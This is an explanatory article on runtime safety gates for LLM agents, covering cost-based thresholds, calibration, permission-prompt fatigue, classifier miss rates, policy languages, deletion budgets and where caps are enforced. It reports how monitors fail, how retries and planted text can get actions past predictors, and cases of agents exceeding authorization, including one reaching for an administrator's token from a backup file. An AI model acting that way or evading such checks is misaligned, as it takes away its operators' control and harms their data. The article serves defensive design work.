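A shop can derive its threshold from the cost of the two errors a gate can make. Let *q* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Assume for now that blocking a harmful action prevents the whole loss. The expected costs are then:

```
cost of running the action  = q × L
cost of blocking the action = (1 − q) × c
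```

Blocking is cheaper when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × c, which rearranges to:

```
block if q > c / (L + c)
```

Suppose each wrongly deleted record costs the shop $2 and each false block costs $10 of an employee's time. The 5,000-row deletion would then cost $10,000 if it were wrong, so the blocking threshold is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%. If the command has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the shop should block it, because running it has an expected cost of $20 and blocking it about $10.

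Irreversibility, severity and scale all enter this formula through L, while likelihood is q. With other invented costs, the threshold changes enormously:

| Situation | L | c | Block if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large deletion without a backup | $10,000 | $10 | 0.1% |
| The same deletion with a tested backup | $200 | $10 | 4.8% |
| Maintenance email | $50 | $10 | 16.7% |
| Urgent repair while the website is down | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33.3% |

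The formula can also set a cap on a measured quantity, such as the number of rows deleted. If the shop's records show that 1% of the agent's deletion commands are wrong, q is 0.01 and L is $2 times the number of rows. Blocking is then cheaper for any deletion of more than 495 rows, which is close to the shop's cap of 500. Code can count the rows, so the only estimate needed is the error rate of past commands, and no model has to predict anything about the current one. The cap should be lower if wrong commands tend to match more rows than correct ones, as the command with the sign-up date did.

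### Turning a score into a probability

The q in the formula has to be a probability. A score of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, and neither is the risk score of 0.8 in SafePred's published example, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a predictor gives every routine deletion a risk score of 0.05, when only one in 10,000 does harm. The gate would block them all if it used that score as q.

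A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 2% of the actions it gives a 2% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. Language models aren't reliably calibrated without training for it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, by having it state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. In a simulated household, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate was 0.42. Training it on the outcomes of its own attempts cut the gap to below 0.12.

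The training used a reward of this form, where c is now the stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is highest on average when the model outputs the true probability. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, an output of 0.10 gives an average reward of 0.91, while an output of 0.50 gives 0.75.

The 0.12 gap is an average over all confidence levels and could be smaller for actions that are almost certainly safe, but it is 120 times the shop's threshold of 0.001. A predictor would have to be far better calibrated than this before the shop could use its probabilities to decide whether to run a large deletion.

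The simplest way to calibrate a score is to log actions and count how many with that score caused harm. For each action, the log should include the score, the actual effect and a later judgment of whether the effect was harmful, which may take weeks if nobody notices the damage at first. If 3 of 6,000 logged actions with a score of 2 caused harm, a score of 2 corresponds to a q of about 0.05%. The log also has to cover actions that the gate blocked, or it will show only how safe the approved actions were. Developers can run blocked actions in a disposable copy of the system, or have a person judge a sample of them.

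If none of *n* similar actions did harm, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 3,000 harmless actions with the same score to show that their risk was below 0.1%. It would have to start again after switching to a model that scored actions differently.

Researchers often report a different measure, *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

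A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks. In Hathidara's tests on recorded runs, a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measures how much of a predictor's accuracy remains in this comparison. In the shop, a predictor that rates all deletions as riskier than edits to a notes file may likewise have an excellent AUROC, but it can't tell the DELETE command with the right date from the one with the wrong date.

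### Reviewing actions below the threshold

People who review the actions that pass the cap approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, but Anthropic describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

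In a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, this is a poor result for a safeguard that many companies rely on.

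Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a model. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. Other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

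| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The false blocks come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The misses come from 52 real cases in which the agent was overeager, meaning it went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both steps together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

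In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Better predictions of the action's effects would not have prevented these errors, because they were about what the user wanted.

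After a block, the agent is told the reason and instructed to look for a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. This limit matters because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would get through at least once 43% of the time.

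In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It is now the default mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much higher miss rate. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk of the action was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The requests were ambiguous on purpose, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since the test.

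The quality of the reviewer should also affect where the shop sets its cap. Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful actions. Ignoring the reviewer's false blocks, the expected cost of a review is:

```
cost of reviewing the action = $2 + q × m × L
```

With the earlier costs of $10,000 and $10, a review is the cheapest choice in these ranges:

| Reviewer | Review if q is between |
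|---|---|
| Misses nothing | 0.02% and 80% |
| Misses 17%, like auto mode on overeager actions | 0.024% and 0.47% |
| Misses 86.4%, like the testers | No value of q |

The shop should let an action run if its risk falls below the range, and the cap should block it if the risk falls above. With a perfect reviewer, the cap would hardly be needed. With one that misses 17%, the shop should block any action with a risk above about 0.5%. With reviewers as inattentive as the testers, it should skip the review and block everything above the original threshold of 0.1%. Better evidence can improve the reviewer, as in CAPER, where observed effects nearly eliminated false blocks.

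### When interventions do harm

The cost formula treats the harm from a false block as fixed and usually small. Anthropic similarly says that a false block in auto mode leads to one retry and that the agent usually finds another way. But for some agents, an interruption can ruin a task that was going well.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would fail. It predicted failure well (AUROC 0.94). When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

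On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly on its own and 38% with the critic undoing actions. Under the same conditions, GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 53.3%.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it often already had the right answer. After losing that step, the agent would abandon the answer and start an unnecessary search. The critic then intervened again, and the agent often failed to recover even with many steps left. A predictor that is right most of the time can still do this damage, because each false alarm may ruin a task that would have succeeded, while a correct alarm often fails to rescue the task.

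Vasudev and colleagues express the balance with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures:

```
change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d
intervention helps if p > d / (r + d)
```

This resembles the cost threshold, with the benefit of a correct intervention, r, in place of L and the damage of a wrong one, d, in place of c. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so intervention should help slightly. In the full test, the success rate rose by 2.8 points with the warnings. If an agent already succeeds at most of its tasks, intervention would lower its success rate unless interventions rarely disrupt it.

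Changing the critic's threshold did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values with Qwen-3-8B on the questions, and even at the best one, 0.7, the agent scored 3 points lower than with no critic. At its usual threshold, the critic produced 51% correct answers, while intervening at random equally often produced 49%. A perfect critic that intervened only in attempts that would otherwise fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. The main limit was the agents' ability to recover from an interruption.

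The experiments counted every failed task equally, but losing a customer database is far worse than getting a trivia question wrong, so these results do not show that gates against harmful actions are a bad idea. A gate that prevents one $10,000 deletion can be worthwhile even if it spoils several routine jobs. The results do show that c should include those spoiled jobs. If one false block in five ruins work worth $500, the average cost of a false block rises from $10 to $110, and the shop's threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

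Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without it, before deploying it. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* adds that such comparisons should allow equal numbers of attempts, since a retry may succeed only because the agent had a second chance. A pilot of this size can show how often a gate disrupts ordinary work, but it will probably contain no disasters, so the shop would still have to estimate L and the rate of harmful actions from other evidence. Vasudev and colleagues also suggest not intervening in the first two steps. A gate against deletions can't follow that advice, because an agent can delete the customer table with its first command.

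## What a cap in code can measure and where it is enforced

The shop's program must compare a number with the threshold the shop has chosen. That number can come from a model's prediction, a value in the tool call, a fixed property of the tool or a measurement during execution.

| Number the cap tests | Example | What the cap guarantees | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's prediction | The predictor expects 5 deleted rows | No action with a predicted effect above the limit runs | The predictor |
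| A value in the call's arguments | A refund of $400 | The tool never receives a value above the limit | That the value controls the effect |
| A fixed property of the tool | Every deletion tool has level 2 | No tool above the permitted level runs | The person who assigned the level |
| A quantity measured during execution | The database has deleted 5,000 rows in an open transaction | No effect above the limit becomes permanent | The count and the rollback |

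### Five predicted rows and 5,000 deleted ones

Suppose the shop lowers its cap to 100 rows per call, so that the agent has to delete records in small batches. An employee asks the agent to remove five duplicate accounts. The agent writes a condition that matches 5,000 customers, but the predictor goes by the request and reports 5 affected rows. The shop could apply its cap in either of these ways:

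```
# Cap on the prediction
if prediction.affected_count > 100: refuse()   # 5, so it passes
run(delete_command)                            # 5,000 rows are gone

# Cap on the measured count
begin_transaction()
deleted = run(delete_command)                  # 5,000
if deleted > 100: rollback()                   # all the rows come back
else: commit()
```

The first version deletes 5,000 customer records, while the second deletes none, regardless of how many rows the predictor reports.

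The second version guarantees that no single call permanently deletes more than 100 customers, as long as the code controls the commit. If the tool accepts several statements at once, the agent could include its own COMMIT, and the deletion would become permanent before the code read the count. So the tool should accept only a single DELETE statement. In MySQL, the command for deleting a whole table also ends the open transaction, so a rollback can't restore the table.

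The count can also be too low. If deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's orders, MySQL counts only the customers, and so does PostgreSQL, another common database. The cap would allow the deletion of 100 customers with 50 orders each, which would also remove 5,000 orders. The shop could count the orders as well, or set up the database to refuse to delete any customer who has orders.

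Without a rollback, a measured cap can only limit the damage. For instance, rsync's deletion limit prevents further deletions but does not restore the files already deleted.

### Argument checks for emails and payments

Sent emails, published posts and many payments cannot be rolled back. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a program for running agents inside other software, lists sending, publishing, deleting and overwriting as potentially irreversible. Its remedies include asking for confirmation and cancelling the action where the tool supports it.

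Code can check a tool call's arguments before the tool acts on them. For an email, it can count the recipients and compare their addresses with a list of permitted ones. For a payment, it can check the amount, the currency and the payee.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy sells this kind of check as a service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released it for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against a set of rules. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, a language for access rules, or describe them in English for automatic translation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that lets only a user called John issue refunds. The central condition is:

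```
principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500
```

The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the user details in this condition come from an identity token that the model can't alter, while the arguments come from the model's own tool call. The model can therefore get the amount wrong. If a customer paid $40 and the model requests a refund of $400, the request still passes the cap. But the tool will pay exactly $400, because it acts on the same number that the code checked. It doesn't act on a prediction, so its actual effects can differ from the predicted ones.

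An argument loses this advantage if it doesn't control the effect. If a developer added a field called `expected_rows` to the deletion tool and capped it at 100, the model could enter 5 and the tool could still delete 5,000 rows, because the cap would again apply only to a prediction. To limit the actual deletion, the tool would have to cancel any deletion larger than the stated number.

An argument can also have a larger effect than it appears to. A single email address may belong to a mailing list with 50,000 subscribers, so the code should look up the list's members before counting recipients. The effect of a limit also depends on the tool's units. A limit of 50,000 allows refunds of up to $500 if the tool works in cents, but up to $50,000 if it works in dollars.

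Even a one-line cap can differ from what its author intended. The AWS page describes its example as a limit of "$500 or less", but the code refuses a refund of exactly $500. AWS's tool for mathematically analysing Cedar rules can find a rule that can never permit anything, such as one that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. It can also show whether an edit makes a set of rules more permissive, but it can't determine whether the shop meant to allow a refund of exactly $500.

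A policy service can also enforce limits on less reliable numbers. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a rule in AgentCore Policy can test a guardrail's score, such as one for how much a text resembles an attack. The gateway applies the limit strictly even though the score is an estimate.

### Progent's rules for each task

The right limits often depend on the task. An agent needs the email tool to email one customer, but not to summarize messages. Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them.

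Each rule in Progent names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can test the length of a list, so the shop could allow an email only if `to.length <= 50`. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules let the agent message that user on Slack but not send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding and the agent still posts the summary.

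An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs another tool. The model can then propose new rules, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent adopts new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked, the update needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval. People can also write general rules that the model's rules can't loosen.

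When GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% without Progent to 1.0% with it on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the quality of the model's rules.

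These benchmarks measure resistance to planted instructions, which is not the shop's problem. The faulty DELETE command uses the right tool for the task, so rules that allow the tool may also allow the mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, which is easy to get wrong.

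### KAIJU's impact levels

A cap can also depend on what kind of tool the agent wants to use. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system for running agents in which code compares each tool call's impact level with two ceilings. The lower ceiling applies:

impact ≤ min(intent, scope cap)

None of these values comes from a language model.

| Value | Who sets it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
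| Impact | The tool's author | 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting |
| Intent | The person or program that starts the task | The highest impact allowed for this task |
| Scope cap | The author of the organization's policy | The highest impact allowed for this tool |

A routine scheduled job runs with an intent of 0, so it can only read. A person normally starts a task with an intent of 1 and needs an explicit override for 2. In one example, a user with an intent of 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the gate blocks the deletion because it has an impact of 2. If the user raised the intent to 2 but the policy capped the tool at 1, the gate would still block the deletion because the lower limit applies.

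The policy must also list the tool as one the agent may use, and an outside service must approve the particular resource. For a drone, this service might check whether a destination is inside permitted airspace. If the service doesn't respond, the gate blocks the call.

The impact levels are too coarse to limit the size of a deletion. Deleting five rows and deleting 5,000 both have an impact of 2, so the gate either blocks both or allows both. The gate sends the tool's name and arguments to the outside service, so the shop could have that service count the matching rows and refuse the deletion if there were too many. The count could still change before the deletion ran.

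A fixed level also doesn't suit a tool that can do many things. A shell command may list files or erase a disk, so KAIJU lets the level depend on the arguments. It searches the text of shell commands for known patterns, but a pattern that matches `rm` would not show what `make clean` deletes in a particular project.

When the gate blocks a step, the model receives only a notice that the step failed. Guerin and Guerin argue that this prevents a model from finding the policy's limits by trial and error. But agents in the CAPER and SafePred experiments often found a safer way to finish when they were given the reason for a block. If an agent has simply made a mistake, explaining the block is probably more useful than keeping the reason secret.

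Guerin and Guerin tested speed and answer quality. They did not measure how much harm the gate prevented, and they note that nobody has formally verified its safety properties.

### Budgets for many small actions

A cap of 100 rows per call does not limit how many rows the agent deletes in total, since 60 permitted calls can delete 6,000. The agent can do this without bad intent, because splitting the job into batches is an obvious next step once it is told the limit. Programmers often split large deletions the same way to avoid slowing down a database.

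Splitting the job doesn't make it safer, because a wrong condition is wrong in every batch. With the shop's earlier figures, 1% of deletion commands are wrong, each wrongly deleted row costs $2 and a false block costs $10. One call of 100 rows has an expected loss of $2, which is less than the roughly $10 cost of blocking it, so a cap that considers each call separately should let all sixty run. But if the sixty calls share one condition, they have a 1% chance of costing $12,000 together, an expected loss of $120. The shop should therefore apply its limit of about 500 rows to the total:

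```
if deleted_so_far + rows_in_this_call >= 500: refuse()
```

The first four calls delete 400 rows. The fifth would bring the total to 500, so the code refuses it. If the budget allowed up to 500 rows, the code would accept the fifth call and refuse the sixth.

Plain Cedar can't express such a budget because it evaluates each request separately. AWS used Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, to add rules that depend on earlier actions. An example policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refuses a transfer when the total over five minutes, including that transfer, reaches 3,000. If each transfer is for 1,000, the gateway refuses the third. The rule counts only transfers made through one named tool, so a company with two payment tools would need rules that cover both.

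An agent can exceed its budget by making several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. A rule that adds up requests blocks the third, but it can be too strict, because an approved transfer that later fails still counts toward the cap.

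Adding up requests doesn't work for the shop's deletions, because a request contains a condition and not a number of rows. The shop can instead keep the running total in the database and lock it during each deletion:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT deleted_today FROM agent_budget FOR UPDATE;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE ...;
-- code reads n, the number of deleted rows
-- n > 100 or deleted_today + n >= 500: ROLLBACK
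-- otherwise: add n to deleted_today and COMMIT
```

A second call has to wait at the SELECT line until the first has finished, and it then reads the updated total.

The shop also has to decide when the total returns to zero. With a daily reset, the agent could still delete nearly 15,000 rows in a month. In AgentCore Policy, a rule can cover at most the past 24 hours of one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's ID, so starting a new session restarts the count. AWS therefore warns against using these rules as a hard limit on a caller who controls the ID. An agent could also exceed the budget by accident if its program opened a new session after every crash. Changing one of these rules also ends the open sessions, so tightening a budget mid-task would reset the count.

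Budgets are also harder to verify than limits on single calls. InfoQ notes that the mathematical analysis available for Cedar doesn't cover rules that depend on earlier events. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

### Knight Capital's position limit

A limit has no effect unless code enforces it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a position limit but had not connected it to the program that sent orders. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the firm led to a loss of more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

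Knight's order program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old part of the program originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003, moved the counting code elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old part. In 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. An instruction meant for the new software then activated the old code on that server, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

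In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked that account to any automated control that could stop new orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the position growing at the start of trading, while the program kept sending orders.

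Knight had an automatic check on the prices of individual orders, but it didn't apply to these 212. It also wouldn't have limited the total, since thousands of orders can each have a reasonable price. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on such controls.

Knight's program was not an LLM agent, but the shop could make the same mistake. If a dashboard only showed the number of deleted rows in red once it passed 500, the deletion would keep running until somebody noticed.

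### Where to enforce the cap

A developer can put the cap in the agent's own program, in a proxy between the agent and its tools, or at the service that carries out the action.

| Place | What the cap covers | How an action can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Every tool call that the program checks | The agent starts other software that acts directly |
| A proxy | All traffic that passes through the proxy | The agent connects to the service by another route |
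| The service | Every request with the restricted credentials | The agent finds credentials with wider powers |

The agent's own program is usually the easiest place to start enforcing a cap. Anthropic's hooks work there, and so does Progent's library mode, which developers build into the agent. A check there can use information that never leaves the program, such as the user's request. But if the agent can run shell commands on the same machine, it may be able to edit the program's settings or start a script that contacts the database directly. It may do this just to fix an error, without any malicious intent.

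A proxy runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't change the proxy's rules by editing local files. Progent also offers a proxy mode for people who don't want to alter an agent's code, and AgentCore's gateway works the same way. AWS argues that checks scattered across many agents and tools become hard to manage, whereas a gateway lets security staff review them in one place. When the gateway lists the available tools for the agent, it can also leave out any that the rules would always refuse.

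The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it. If the shop gives its agent a database password and an open network connection, the agent can accidentally bypass the gateway. The shop should therefore keep the password in the gateway and block the agent's direct connections to the database.

Restricted credentials work whichever route a request takes, because the service itself refuses anything they don't permit. A credential that worked only in staging would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent had assumed. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists overly broad access tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services, and counts the system that issues credentials among the parts whose failure undermines everything else.

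Most services offer only coarse permissions, however. A database account either may or may not delete from a table, and there is rarely a setting for 100 rows at a time. The shop can add one by storing the capped deletion inside the database as a function. In PostgreSQL, the permissions might look like this:

```
REVOKE DELETE ON customers FROM shop_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_old_customers(date) TO shop_agent;
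```

The function runs with its owner's permissions. It counts the deleted rows, checks the budget and, if either limit is exceeded, raises an error that cancels the deletion. The agent's account can call the function but can't delete customers any other way. The shop must make sure the account can't change the function or the running total. It should also check that no other role gives the account permission to delete, since the first line removes only the permission granted to the account directly.

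An outside email or payment provider may not let the shop install such a function. If the provider has no suitable limit of its own, the shop can keep the provider's credentials in a proxy that counts recipients or adds up payments. The agent can then send emails and payments only through the proxy.

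## Whether the cap protects when the prediction is wrong

A proxy can count recipients or add up payments, but some harms don't come with a number. No software can count how hard a configuration change will be to undo, so a gate like Khan's tests a model's score instead. Written out in full, the argument that such a cap still protects people looks like this:

1. The rule is fixed in code.
2. Every action passes through the rule.
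3. The number that the rule tests tracks the action's real effect.

Therefore the harm from any one action is bounded, even if the model is mistaken or manipulated.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because an action with too large an effect would produce too large a number and the rule would refuse it. Limiting the total effect of many actions also requires a budget. A cap on a predicted score easily satisfies the first premise, because no prompt can change `if score >= 4: refuse()`.

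Making the second premise true takes engineering, partly because people create exceptions to save time. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its classifier, but it still allows file edits inside the project without checking them. Developers also have to decide what happens if the predictor times out and there is no score to compare. The safe choice is to refuse the action. Developers can test this by attempting a forbidden action through every route and checking that the gate stops it.

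Better code around the comparison can't make the third premise true, as it can the others, because with a predicted score the premise depends on a model. The argument is meant to show that the cap protects against a mistaken model, but if the same model proposes the action and scores it, accepting the third premise means assuming that the model is not mistaken.

The cap can work even if the predicted scores aren't exact. With a threshold of 4, it doesn't matter whether the predictor scores a disastrous deletion at 4 or 5, or a harmless edit at 1 or 3. The cap fails to protect only when the predictor gives a 3 or lower to an action that deserves a 4 or 5.

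### Misses and repeated attempts

The *miss rate*, *m*, is the chance that an action that should score at or above the threshold gets a score below it. If 100 of the agent's proposed commands deserve a 4 or 5 and the predictor gives five of them a lower score, *m* is 5%. The cap will not stop those five, though a reviewer may still stop some of them.

An agent that is refused may try again. If each attempt has the same miss rate and the errors are independent, the chance that the cap stops all *k* attempts is (1 − m)^k, so:

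chance of at least one miss in k attempts = 1 − (1 − m)^k

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 17% | 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

A miss rate of 5% may be optimistic. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, and Ji and colleagues measured an 81% miss rate on requests they had deliberately made ambiguous. Both figures are for models that approve or block actions, but scoring actions involves much the same difficulty.

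Some agents keep trying after a hard limit blocks them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports tests of coding agents in which a gate in code blocked certain destructive operations. In 85 of 90 steps, the agents never attempted such an operation. In the other five, the gate blocked 11 requests, all from an agent called OpenCode. Seven came from a single step, in which OpenCode tried to clear a lock in a calendar system using several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. None of the seven reached the calendar system, and OpenCode openly reported that the gate had blocked it.

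That gate blocked the seventh request as reliably as the first. A predictor with a 5% miss rate and independent errors would have had about a 30% chance of letting at least one of the seven through.

Limiting the number of attempts can reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents such a limit for Codex, where a separate model reviews some of the agent's actions. The program interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. With a miss rate of 5%, stopping after three attempts keeps the chance of at least one miss to 14%. But any result other than a refusal resets the count of refusals in a row. An agent that does other, approved work between attempts might therefore make ten attempts before the program stops it, which raises the chance to 40%.

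The shop would do better to count refusals for each table and not reset the count when the agent does something unrelated. The code could also keep each action's highest score, so that proposing the action again can't lower it. This would have helped in the household simulation, where Zhao and colleagues saw the predictor block an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and then allow it on the second attempt. Keeping the highest score works only if the code can recognize the second action as a repeat, which is hard when the agent has rewritten the command.

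A strict limit also has a drawback, because many second attempts are improvements. OpenAI said, according to Claw Times, that Codex found a safer way to proceed after more than half of the refusals in the company's internal use.

### One false belief behind every prediction

The formula assumes that prediction errors are independent, but one mistake about the environment can make every prediction wrong in the same way. If the predictor treats the production database as a test copy, it will give every deletion a low score.

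Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous deletions, and the average miss rate is 5% in both cases:

| | Independent errors | One shared false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten get through | Practically zero | 5% |

If the agent and the predictor share a false belief, retrying doesn't help the agent get an action past the gate, but running the predictor again doesn't help the gate catch the error either. Failures are rarer and much larger. Retry limits are useless because the cap never refuses anything. A budget on measured rather than predicted effects would still stop the agent partway.

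Anthropic lists this kind of error among the main reasons that agents take dangerous actions, and calls it an honest mistake. Its examples are an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test resource, and an agent mistaking someone else's code branch for its own. The deletion at PocketOS would be another case if the agent's later explanation was accurate.

A second model may make the same mistake. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) took desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the environment so that an easy way of finishing would do damage. In one task, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites. Deleting all the history completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

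The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model from another company, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checked each action before it ran. The checker had the user's request, a screenshot and a structured description of the screen. Of the 45 tasks, 17 ended in damage without the checker and 15 with it. The checker turned one harmful run into a safe one and stopped another harmful run, but it also stopped a run that would have gone well.

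This checker was the best of the four in a separate test on single actions. It classified all 49 actions from ordinary tasks correctly, but on 58 actions from the altered tasks, none of the four got more than 57% right. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for a checker to recognize. A difference of two tasks is small, and the models date from 2025, so newer checkers may do better.

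The natural remedy is to look up the fact in question. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a code project, Claude Code now gives its classifier the output of `git status`, which lists that work. The classifier's input also includes whether an upload's destination is public or private. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic made changes of this kind, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The figures are for deliberate attacks, so they don't apply directly to honest mistakes. But looking up a fact can correct a false belief that a second opinion may not, provided somebody thought to look up the right fact.

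### Text that sways the predictor

Planted instructions that could influence the reviewer could also influence the predictor. If they lower a score from 5 to 2, the cap will let the action through. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. For a cap on a predicted score, this means assuming that an attacker who can get instructions to the predictor can choose the score.

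Text can mislead a predictor even when nobody intends it to. A script may contain an outdated comment saying that it touches only test data. The agent's own description of its action can also mislead the predictor. The first form in *Dry-Run* includes a sentence about the action's purpose. If the shop's agent writes "remove customers who have ordered nothing for seven years", the predictor may estimate 200 rows without noticing that the command selects customers by sign-up date.

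A developer can reduce the risk by using a separate predictor that doesn't receive such text. Claude Code's classifier, for example, receives neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools, where outside text usually enters. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions when the company tried including both.

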